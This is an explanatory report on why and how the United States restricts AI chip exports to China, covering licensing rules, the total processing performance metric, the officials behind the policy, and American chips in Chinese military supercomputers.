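# Why the United States restricts AI chip exports: the arguments from military use, misuse and artificial general intelligence

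## How the United States controls exports of AI chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, the specialised processors used to build and run artificial intelligence, and aims the restrictions mainly at China. Exporters need a government licence to send the most capable chips, or the tools to make them, to certain countries or users. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first broad rule in October 2022. The Biden and Trump administrations have both rewritten it since, tightening it in some ways and loosening it in others. Officials have defended the controls by pointing to China's military, to harmful uses of AI such as cyberattacks, and to the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work) was near.

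### What the chips do and who makes them

An AI model such as a chatbot consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and running it means multiplying large grids of numbers. An ordinary processor has a small number of powerful cores and suits tasks that go one step after another. A graphics processing unit (GPU), first designed to draw images, has thousands of simpler cores that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that GPUs became the standard hardware for AI because grid multiplication splits easily into parallel pieces. In 2017 Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, began adding circuits specifically for multiplying grids. The first version could multiply two four-by-four grids and add a third in a single tick of the chip's clock, a calculation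 that takes 64 multiply-and-add steps.

A 16-bit number takes up half the memory of a 32-bit one, and the chip processes it faster. It is less precise, but AI models tolerate the loss well. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years. The computing demand of large AI models doubles every six to ten months, so developers have had to use more chips as well. Compute is the usual word for a developer's total computing power.

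Developers use compute in two ways. The first is training, which produces the weights. The developer starts with random weights, has the model predict the next piece of a text, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Repeating this over trillions of words occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. The chips share the work and must keep exchanging results, so the speed of training depends on the links between chips as well as on how fast each chip calculates.

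Running a finished model, called inference, does not change its weights. The model produces its answer one fragment at a time, and the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again for each fragment. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, therefore often limits the speed of inference. Training now also involves inference, because developers train models partly by running them on huge numbers of problems and rewarding the successes. The same chips can do both jobs, so a country short of chips can train fewer large models and run fewer copies of the ones it has.

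Nvidia designs its chips in California but owns no chip factories. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chips with machines from a handful of Dutch, American and Japanese firms, and most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor comes from South Korea. Nvidia's American rivals AMD and Intel have narrowed its lead in performance, but Del Sozzo and colleagues judge that they have not narrowed it enough to shift the market much. Because there are so few suppliers, a rule that binds them covers most of the world's advanced AI chips. The controls also have to account for finished chips that can travel from Taiwan to a customer in Asia without entering the United States.

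### How a licence works

The legal basis for the chip controls is the Export Control Reform Act, which President Trump signed in August 2018 as part of that year's defence bill. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) that the Act authorises a list of controlled items, a ban on unauthorised exports of them, and a licensing system. The Act also allows BIS to put a rule into force without first publishing a draft for comment. BIS issued most of the chip rules as "interim final" rules, which take effect before it collects comments.

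An exporter first classifies the product. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) added two entries to its control list: 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. If an entry covers both the product and its destination, the exporter must apply for a licence, and BIS reviews the application with other departments. BIS expected the two entries to add about 1,600 applications a year.

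An application's chances depend heavily on the review policy that BIS attaches to it. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a licence unless the applicant gives them a reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its facts. The first rule used both policies for equipment going to advanced chip factories in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced a presumption of denial for factories with Chinese owners and case-by-case review for those owned by multinationals. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) extended the chip controls to several dozen more countries and set a presumption of approval for most of them, while keeping the presumption of denial for China and other countries under a US arms embargo. A licence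 requirement is therefore not necessarily a ban, and the government can open or close a trade by changing the review policy without changing the list of controlled chips.

Other controls depend on the buyer. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually refuses. The 2022 rule restated the legal test for listing, which is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that an organisation has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides. A majority can add a name, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. Under a policy issued the same month as the 2022 rule, if a host government blocks an American check on a buyer for 60 days,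 BIS places the buyer on a separate Unverified List. After a further 60-day process, the buyer can be added to the Entity List.

An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with an item, whatever the item's performance. The 2022 rule requires a licence for a range of goods, including some chips below the performance limit, if the exporter knows that they will go into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system capable of at least 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations a second) in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. The control is weak because it depends on the exporter's knowledge. An exporter can check a chip's speed on a data sheet but has to take the customer's plans largely on trust, and even an honest first buyer may resell. Moving a lawfully exported item to a forbidden user or use is called diversion. BIS can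 avoid relying on the exporter's knowledge by telling a company directly that a particular sale or product needs a licence. The government restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in this way in April 2025, without publishing a new rule.

To reach chips that never enter the United States, BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) describes the principle: American jurisdiction extends to certain goods made abroad with US technology, software or tools. For AI chips in the 2022 version, the test had three parts:

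- The chip is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or comes from a factory whose essential equipment is.
- Its performance meets the limits in the control list.
- The seller knows that it is going to China, or into a product that is.

Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American design software and American machines, so the first condition is almost always met. The rule covers a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a Chinese designer, just as it covers an Nvidia chip. BIS wrote a similar rule for supercomputers and another, covering a wider range of goods, for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List.

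Controls based on where chips are sent leave two further gaps. A Chinese company can buy chips for a subsidiary in another country, although this has required a licence since November 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters of that requirement in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A Chinese company can also rent computing power over a network from a data centre abroad, known as remote access, without importing any chips. When a commenter raised this after the first rule, the Bureau replied in 2023 that it shared the concern and was still considering what to do. It acted in November 2026 with the rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence, not the usual meaning of AI that far exceeds human ability, because an executive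 order had substituted the term for "artificial intelligence" in official texts.

### Total processing performance

The control list needs a number that separates an AI chip from an ordinary one. That number is total processing performance (TPP): trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. The 2022 rule already used this product, and the Bureau of Industry and Security gave it its name and present formula in 2023:

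TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length)

The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. Multiplying by bit length puts different number formats on one scale, since a chip can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time. If the formats give different results, exporters use the highest. They use the chip's theoretical maximum speed and leave out the extra speed that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros.

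Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020, performs 156 trillion 16-bit multiply-and-add steps per second, or 312 trillion operations. Its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. At 8 bits it performs 624 trillion operations, and 624 × 8 gives 4,992 again. The same arithmetic on Nvidia's specifications for three later chips gives the following:

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
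|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 |
| A800 (80 GB) | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 |

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for sale to China only if it had a TPP of 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia cut this to 400, kept the TPP the same, and sold the new version as the A800, which it could export to China without a licence for about a year. It also slowed the link on its next and much faster chip, the H100, and called that version the H800. A slower link reduces performance somewhat when thousands of chips train a model together, but each chip still calculates as fast as before.

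In October 2023 BIS dropped the link test, and both chips fell under the control. It also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. This covers smaller chips whose TPP is under 4,800 but high for their size, and which a buyer could otherwise link together in larger numbers. A chip also needed a licence if it had a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2, or a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6.

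Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under these limits. Its TPP is 2,368, just below the limit of 2,400, and its area of about 814 square millimetres gives it a performance density of 2.9, below the limit of 3.2. Its memory bandwidth is nearly twice that of the A100. TPP does not account for memory, so a chip with a low TPP can be poor for training but still very good at running models.

The H200 has a TPP almost seven times that of the H20 and more than three times the original limit. Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has reviewed applications to export it to China case by case. This policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and BIS gave the H200 and AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900, as examples. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimated that the policy could shrink the performance gap between controlled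 and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. The H200 still needs a licence, however, so the gap narrows for Chinese buyers only to the extent that BIS approves sales.

TPP can also be added up across chips, so it can measure the computing power of a whole data centre. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), the remote access rule applies above a combined TPP of 12,000,000, which is equivalent to about 760 H200s.

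### Chronology

- October 2022: BIS issues the first rule on AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking tools.
- October 2023: BIS drops the link-speed test, adds performance density and covers more countries.
- December 2024: The Bureau of Industry and Security adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme with compliance due from 15 May, according to Hogan Lovells (2025).
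- April 2025: The government tells Nvidia that it needs a licence to sell the H20 to China.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule and not enforce it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.
- July 2025: The government reverses its position on the H20 and assures Nvidia that it will grant licences.
- December 2025: President Trump announces that he will allow H200 sales to China for a 25% fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury.
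- January 2026: BIS moves the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- November 2026: BIS issues the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announcement, and the rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

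## The reasons in the rules and the reasons officials recall

BIS begins each rule with a preamble that explains why the government needs the rule. The preamble does not bind exporters, but it is the government's formal account of its reasons, and that account changed considerably between 2022 and 2026. In interviews, former officials have given other reasons for the same controls. Some of them had AGI in mind, which is not in any of the lists of harms that BIS published.

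| Rule | Harms that BIS named | Who might cause them |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Better nuclear weapons and missiles; faster military decisions; electronic warfare; surveillance of citizens | The Chinese state |
| October 2023 | The same, plus AI models that improve weapons and military planning; cyber attacks | The Chinese state |
| December 2024 | Military and intelligence uses; weapons of mass destruction made by non-experts; offensive cyber operations; mass surveillance | The Chinese state and non-experts |
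| January 2025 | The same as in December 2024 | "Malicious actors", including non-state ones |
| January 2026 | None; BIS cited American "technological superiority" | None named |
| November 2026 | More effective weapons; cyber-espionage and disruption; theft of algorithms; disinformation | Companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo |

### How the wording changed

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote mainly about what it believed China was already doing. It said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military planning and improve the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and was using AI tools to track its citizens "without regard for basic human rights". BIS also cited a 2021 US intelligence assessment that China intended to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. It described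 AI as one way of processing data, alongside conventional supercomputing. The formal legal ground for controlling the chips was "regional stability", a standing category in the export rules.

These reasons concern the Chinese state, but the rule covered every buyer in China. BIS justified this by citing military-civil fusion, China's policy of removing barriers between the defence sector and civilian research and industry. BIS argued that, because of this policy, exporters could no longer tell which goods would end up in a weapons programme. Every later argument about military use relies on this reasoning, since most advanced chips go to commercial firms.

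A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added AI models to the argument, because chips could be used to train models that help make better weapons. BIS singled out "large dual-use AI foundation models", which are big general-purpose models with civilian and military uses. It listed eight military applications, including target recognition, guidance for hypersonic weapons and cyber attacks. It had also learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits could train models almost as well as the controlled ones. On human rights, it cited the US government's 2019 decision to put Xinjiang's regional police and eighteen of its local bureaus on the Entity List for their part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities.

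The rules first mentioned non-experts in December 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted high-bandwidth memory. A month later, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, cited assessments by the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security. It gave the example of a model trained on chemical or biological data that could supply laboratory protocols and help an amateur fix mistakes. In 2022, BIS had used "weapons of mass destruction" to refer to a nuclear state running better simulations, but by 2025 the same phrase also covered a small group making a pathogen with a model's help. The wording also shifted from what China "is using" to how models "could" lower barriers or "may" help an attacker, so the government was now relying on a forecast.

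The Trump administration's first major chip rule, which eased licensing for the H200 in January 2026, used different terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified it by citing the need to maintain American technological superiority and the security benefits of leading in AI. Officials can evidently use the goal of leadership to argue for selling chips as well as withholding them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security listed harms again in its remote access rule of November 2026. It named cyber-espionage, "algorithmic theft, and weaponized disinformation" alongside weapons of mass destruction and conventional arms. Cyber attacks had been in the text since 2023, so the additions were disinformation and the theft of algorithms. The list omits the surveillance of Chinese citizens, which was prominent in 2022.

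"Super Intelligence", a phrase used throughout the 2026 rule, is the new official name for AI under Executive Order 14434, so its use doesn't show that the rule rests on a belief in AGI. In the accompanying press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the United States as the global leader in "super intelligence technology", which makes sense only if the technology already exists.

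### What former officials remember

Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford University, interviewed more than ten former officials and policy experts for an account that WIRED published in August 2025. He found that supporters of the 2022 controls had different dangers in mind. Some were thinking of AGI and the advantage it might give the first country to build it. Others worried about specific capabilities that AI might soon provide, and others about the Chinese military having a supercomputer.

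Officials with different concerns could support the same rule because their concerns involved the same chips. An official who thought AGI unlikely could still want to keep American processors out of weapons laboratories, and a colleague who cared little about any particular laboratory could want to limit China's total computing power. Their disagreement would matter only when somebody had to decide how strict the limit should be or when to lift it.

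The published rules support some of the recollections better than others. The military supercomputer appears in the 2022 preamble, and specific capabilities take up much of the preambles from 2023 onwards. The evidence for the AGI motive is testimony given almost three years after the 2022 rule. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than eight weeks after BIS issued that rule, and talk of AGI in Washington became far more common afterwards. An official looking back from 2025 might sincerely overestimate how much AGI had concerned him, and would have some reason to want to seem far-sighted. The sample of about ten people is also too small to show how common each view was.

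Documents from before ChatGPT help to check what officials later recalled. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published within days of the first rule by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, treated the controls as a policy on AI and called them a landmark in US-China relations. Outside readers could therefore see at the time that the controls reached well beyond a few military computers. This supports the officials who say they wanted to limit Chinese AI in general, but it does not confirm that they expected AGI. They could have wanted to hold back China's AI because of the technology's ordinary military and economic value.

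### From a think tank to the White House

Several people behind the controls had worked on the idea before they entered government. Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency, founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in 2019. Its first large grant came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also paid for research on the risks of very advanced AI. Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan and Ben Buchanan worked at CSET.

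The centre's researchers developed the case for targeting chips. Buchanan argued in a 2020 paper that modern AI depends on algorithms, data and computing power. Algorithms and data are easy to copy, while chips are physical objects that few companies can make. In the same year, Khan and Alexander Mann explained that old or general-purpose chips were a poor substitute because a developer who relied on them would spend far more money and electricity on the same training. They also noted that much of the supply chain lay in the United States and allied democracies. Together, these points show how an export agency can act on a general wish to stay ahead in AI. They apply whatever one expects AI to become, which may be why the policy attracted people who disagreed about AGI.

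Congress had meanwhile set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the same 2018 defence bill that contained the Export Control Reform Act. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Matheny was a member. In its final report of March 2021, the commission recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. It also urged the government to reach an agreement with the Netherlands and Japan to deny China the most advanced chipmaking machines.

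Matheny joined the White House that month and left in mid-2022, before the first rule appeared, to run the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Chhabra became the senior director for technology at the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy and defence staff, where Khan also worked. Buchanan also joined the White House and later became its special adviser on AI. The links to the commission were public. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, spoke at its technology summit in July 2021. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2021) said the choice was whether to find the will and resources "to alter the course of the digital revolution". On 30 September 2022, a week before the rule, Chhabra took part in a discussion of technology competition with China at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, which published it as *Global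 China* (2022).

This history makes it easier to believe the officials who say they had long-range concerns about AI, because the arguments were written down two years before the rule and did not come from the excitement over ChatGPT. It also shows how much of the policy came from a small group, whose views may differ from those of the departments that approved the text.

### "As large of a lead as possible"

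Sullivan gave the clearest public statement of the new approach on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the rule. He was speaking at a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work. CSIS's *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag* identified four pillars in the speech, including investment in science and the training of skilled workers. Export controls were in the part about protecting American technology.

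Sullivan said the United States had followed a "sliding scale" that kept it only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He said this was no longer enough for foundational technologies such as advanced chips, and that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". This went further than the commission's advice eighteen months earlier to stay at least two generations ahead.

On a sliding scale, the US government raises the limit as American industry improves, so China receives better chips every few years but stays the same distance behind. With a fixed limit, which the 2022 rule used, the distance grows each time an American company releases a faster chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that speed doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, the best chips after four years would be about seven times as fast as a fixed limit allowed.

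Sullivan did not base this policy on AGI. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022), he said that advances in computing were "new sources of economic growth" and were also driving military modernisation. He placed biotechnology and clean energy, which are not routes to AGI, in the same group of vital technologies. Still, the wish for the largest possible lead fits poorly with a narrow concern about military supercomputers. Stopping those requires keeping chips from particular laboratories, whereas a maximum lead makes more sense for someone who believes that the value of AI keeps rising with the amount of compute behind it.

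Sullivan was also thinking about Russia, which the United States and its allies had cut off from many chips after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. He concluded from the results that export controls could be "a new strategic asset" that would "impose costs on adversaries" and wear down their forces over time (quoted in Steinfeld, 2025). On this view, the government uses controls to weaken a rival as well as to keep dangerous items from dangerous buyers.

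### The White House and the Commerce Department

The National Security Council could push for such a policy, but the Commerce Department had to write it, defend it to companies and enforce it. The two saw it somewhat differently. Commerce must promote American business as well as restrict some of its sales, and it hears first from the companies that lose customers.

Alan Estevez became head of the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2022 after a long career in the Defense Department. In the press release for the first rule, he said his "north star" was keeping sensitive technologies "with military applications" away from China's military, intelligence and security services. That aim is narrower than seeking the largest possible lead. It covers only certain users and military uses, so it is no reason to deny a chip to a buyer who would never pass it on to those users. Estevez has continued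 to defend the controls since leaving office, in The Wire China's interview *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*.

Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, was sceptical about how much controls could achieve. "Trying to hold China back is a fool's errand," she told *The Wall Street Journal* in December 2024. She saw the controls as speed bumps and thought the United States would win by innovating faster, helped by the $52 billion that Congress had provided for the chip industry. She still approved four rounds of restrictions, so her doubts were about what controls could do alone.

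Officials showed the same difference of emphasis when they announced the AI Diffusion Rule a month later. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), Sullivan said that the rule would keep "frontier AI training infrastructure" in the United States and closely allied countries. Raimondo spoke of managing security risks without stifling innovation, and of sharing the benefits with partners. Matthew Borman, a senior BIS official, mentioned weapons systems and other military activities. Of the three accounts, Sullivan's was the closest to the idea of a lead in AI itself.

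The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to reconcile these positions when it answered public comments on the first rule. One commenter cited Sullivan's "sliding scale" remarks and warned that acting alone would alienate allies. BIS replied in 2023 that the 2022 controls were consistent with Sullivan's policy, and that it had imposed them because of how fast technology was advancing in sensitive military areas and in areas that affect human rights. In answer to another comment, it agreed that continued trade with China was important.

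Under President Trump, the agency's limited role in making the policy became more visible. By August 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was bypassing the bureaucracy and negotiating directly with the president, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). When the remote access rule appeared in November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely say so plainly that others wrote their rules. The preamble is still the official statement of reasons, but it is a poor guide to what BIS itself thought.

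### The charge of economic containment

China's government has never accepted the security explanation. The day after the first rule was issued, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its "sci-tech hegemony" and hold back Chinese companies. In December 2022 China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization, arguing that the United States was stretching the idea of national security to cover ordinary commerce. Some Western writers also see the controls as part of an economic strategy. An essay in Phenomenal World (2025) groups them with the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chip factories, as part of a shift in US policy from targeting individual Chinese firms to targeting China's place in global supply chains.

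The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2023 that it had not imposed the controls "as protective trade measures". In April of that year, Sullivan rejected the Chinese description of a "technology blockade" and said the restrictions covered a narrow slice of technology. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said that month that the government did not use such tools to gain an economic advantage.

The charge can mean two things, and they are not equally well supported. If it means protectionism, it is weak. A protectionist government shields its companies from foreign competition, whereas these rules have made American companies lose some of their largest customers. BIS conceded in 2023 that Chinese suppliers might fill the gap. Nvidia redesigned its products twice to keep selling to China, which suggests that the policy was not meant to favour it.

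Containment is harder to dismiss as a motive. A government that wanted to slow China's economy might well accept losses for its own firms, and the controls apply to Chinese hospitals and banks as well as to weapons laboratories. One commenter told BIS that Chinese military systems mostly use older chips made in China, which would weaken the military reason for the controls. BIS agreed that this was true of some weapons but said that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design weapons need advanced chips.

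Some of the government's own language also supports the Chinese reading. The Export Control Reform Act makes American leadership in science, technology and manufacturing a part of national security, so the law does not separate economic strength from security. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security complained that China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips was eroding the technological lead of America and its partners. Steinfeld describes the Biden administration's logic as hampering China's technical development "and by extension, its military capabilities", which makes economic harm the means of weakening China's military.

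The exemptions suggest that the controls were not meant to damage China's economy. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left out many chips that manufacturers neither design nor market for data centres, and it said that it had never meant to cover telecommunications equipment or older types of chip. The strongest evidence is from November 2026, when BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a customer, from the new limits on remote access. These systems earn a great deal of money for China's largest internet companies, so a government trying to damage the Chinese economy would have restricted them first.

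On balance, the security aim looks sincere, and officials seem to have foreseen and accepted the economic damage. But their denials of an economic aim are too strong. Sullivan gave both economic growth and military modernisation as reasons for caring about computing. Military-civil fusion also makes the security argument very hard to refute, because any civilian use of a general-purpose chip might later help the military. The distinction between economic and military aims would hardly have mattered to an official who expected AGI, since such a system would combine both kinds of power.

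### Why the rules name military uses

If AGI was among the motives in 2022, the Export Control Reform Act partly explains why the rule does not mention it. The Act directs BIS to control items that could be used in military programmes that threaten the United States or its allies, that could spread weapons of mass destruction, or that could undermine foreign policy, including the protection of human rights. The 2022 preamble follows these grounds closely, and a forecast about machines that match human intellect would not have clearly fit any of them.

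The emphasis on weapons of mass destruction stems from a limit on the legal power of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS wanted to stop American engineers from helping advanced chip factories in China, even when the equipment they serviced contained nothing American. But its power over what citizens do abroad covers a short list of activities, chiefly work connected with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence, so it had to connect chip factories to such weapons. When a commenter questioned the link, BIS acknowledged in 2023 that some of the work might be unrelated to these weapons, but saw "a significant possibility" that it would be related.

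BIS could also support a military argument with Entity List decisions going back to 2015 on Chinese supercomputers and nuclear weapons, whereas for AGI it would have had only the predictions of researchers who disagreed with one another. Other departments had to approve the text, and an official who thought AGI fanciful could still agree to a sentence about missiles. The wording also had to persuade allies and withstand any challenge at the World Trade Organization, whose rules make an exception for goods that supply "a military establishment". No public document shows that the drafters weighed these points, but each would have given them a reason to emphasise military use.

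Legal caution doesn't fully explain the military wording of the 2022 rules, which was partly a choice. The Act exempts BIS from the usual way companies challenge federal rules in court, so the agency had little reason to fear a legal challenge. It could also have relied on the Act's language about technological leadership, as it did in January 2026 to loosen the controls.

That choice affected what the public could dispute. BIS received 43 relevant comments on the first rule, covering 78 topics, and had to respond to the point about older chips in Chinese weapons. Commenters could not ask it to defend a forecast of AGI because it had not published one.

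## American chips in Chinese military supercomputers

The military argument for the controls is older than the worry about AI. The argument is that scientists can improve Chinese weapons by simulating them on supercomputers that use American chips, or Chinese chips designed with American software. The US government acted on this reasoning in 2015, when it stopped Intel from supplying parts for Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer that was then the fastest in the world.

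### What the machines compute

A hypersonic missile flies at more than five times the speed of sound, so the air heats it severely and pushes on it in ways that engineers cannot calculate by hand. Instead, they divide the space around the missile into millions of small cells, and a computer calculates the pressure, temperature and speed of the air in each one, repeating the calculation for each tiny step in time. Designers have to compare hundreds or thousands of combinations of heat, lift and drag, and testing them all physically would cost too much. Iain Boyd, a national security researcher at the University of Colorado Boulder, told *The Washington Post* that without supercomputers this "could take a decade" (republished by the university, 2021).

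China has not announced a nuclear test since 1996, so its weapons scientists rely on computers to predict whether an ageing warhead would still work and how a modified design would explode. Their programs divide the warhead into cells and calculate how shock waves, flowing metal, neutrons and radiation move through them over a few millionths of a second.

Both kinds of program usually need 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 significant digits. A 32-bit number holds about seven and a 16-bit number about three. Suppose the pressure is 1.0004 in one cell and 1 in the next. A 16-bit format rounds both to 1, so the simulation has no pressure difference to move the air. Small errors can also grow over millions of steps, because each step starts from the rounded results of the previous one. AI training can use less precise numbers because it keeps correcting the weights, and a slight error in a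 weight's fourth digit barely changes the model's answer.

Chip designers have focused on the AI market. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 2.05 to 3.79 years, much more slowly than their 16-bit speed. The best chip for AI is therefore less and less likely to be the best chip for simulating a warhead.

There is some direct evidence that a shortage of computing power has held back Chinese weapons work. Ye Youda, a scientist on China's hypersonic programme, complained in a Chinese journal that the project's supercomputer was only a tenth as fast as its American counterpart (Chen, *Chinese supercomputer 'too slow' to compete in race for hypersonic weapons*). Scientists who want a bigger computer have an incentive to make such complaints, but few other insiders have commented publicly.

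### Tianhe-2 and the refusal of Intel's chips

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university in Changsha, built Tianhe-2 with about 80,000 Intel processors. China planned to use newer Intel chips to raise the machine's speed from 33 petaflops to more than 110, according to Fox Business' *The U.S. Government Crushes Intel Corporation's Chinese Supercomputer Chip Sales*. In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to ship Inspur, a Chinese server maker, parts for certain supercomputer projects. Intel told The Register (2015) that it applied for the licence and the department refused.

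In February 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put NUDT and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin on the Entity List. BIS wrote in *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) that NUDT had used American parts to build Tianhe-2 and an earlier machine, Tianhe-1A, and that both were "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". It gave no evidence for this belief. BIS chose a fairly mild licensing policy for the four Chinese organisations, case-by-case review, while seven Pakistani and Emirati names in the same notice got a presumption of denial.

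China then turned to its own chips. In 2016 Sunway TaihuLight, a machine with Chinese processors, took first place in the TOP500 ranking of the world's fastest computers. Around 2018 NUDT finished upgrading Tianhe-2 with an accelerator it had designed itself.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the Entity List in June 2019. Its *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) named the computer maker Sugon, the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology and NUDT as the leaders of China's work on exascale computers, which perform a million trillion operations a second. Sugon had publicly acknowledged military customers, and the Jiangnan institute belonged to a research arm of the army's general staff.

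### Phytium and Cadence

Phytium Technology, which designs server processors, was founded in 2014 by a state electronics company, the Tianjin city government and the Tianjin supercomputing centre, which NUDT runs. The Washington Post's *China builds advanced weapons systems using American chip technology* (2021) traced Phytium's chips to the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center, a complex in Sichuan headed by a major general. The US government had blacklisted the complex in 1999 over missile proliferation.

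The centre unveiled a supercomputer in May 2016, and its scientists wrote in 2018 and 2019 that their calculations ran on Phytium chips. Former US officials and Western analysts told The Washington Post that the machine simulated the heat and drag on hypersonic vehicles. The scientists' papers do not discuss hypersonic weapons, so the link to those weapons depends on the officials and analysts, many of whom spoke anonymously.

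Phytium relied on several foreign companies to produce its chips. It was a customer of Cadence and Synopsys, two Californian firms whose software nearly every Chinese chip designer used. Alchip, a Taiwanese company, handled the final stage of design, and TSMC manufactured the chips. The reporters described this trade as legal in the version of the article that the University of Colorado Boulder republished. But Cadence later admitted supplying design tools to NUDT and Phytium without the required licences. Phytium had signed an agreement with Alchip that the chips were not for military use, and TSMC said it was not aware of any such use.

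The Bureau of Industry and Security added Phytium, two other chip designers and four supercomputing centres to the Entity List on 8 April 2021, with a presumption that it would deny licences for exports to them. In *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021), the bureau wrote that the seven supported China's military actors, its military modernisation "and/or" its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but did not specify which organisation had done what.

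A later criminal case showed in much more detail how the design software reached the military. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to break export controls, subject to a judge's approval. According to the Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, the company and its Chinese subsidiary exported design tools to NUDT at least 59 times without a licence, under the alias Central South CAD Center. Employees installed hardware on the university's campus. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, put the sales at $45.3 million.

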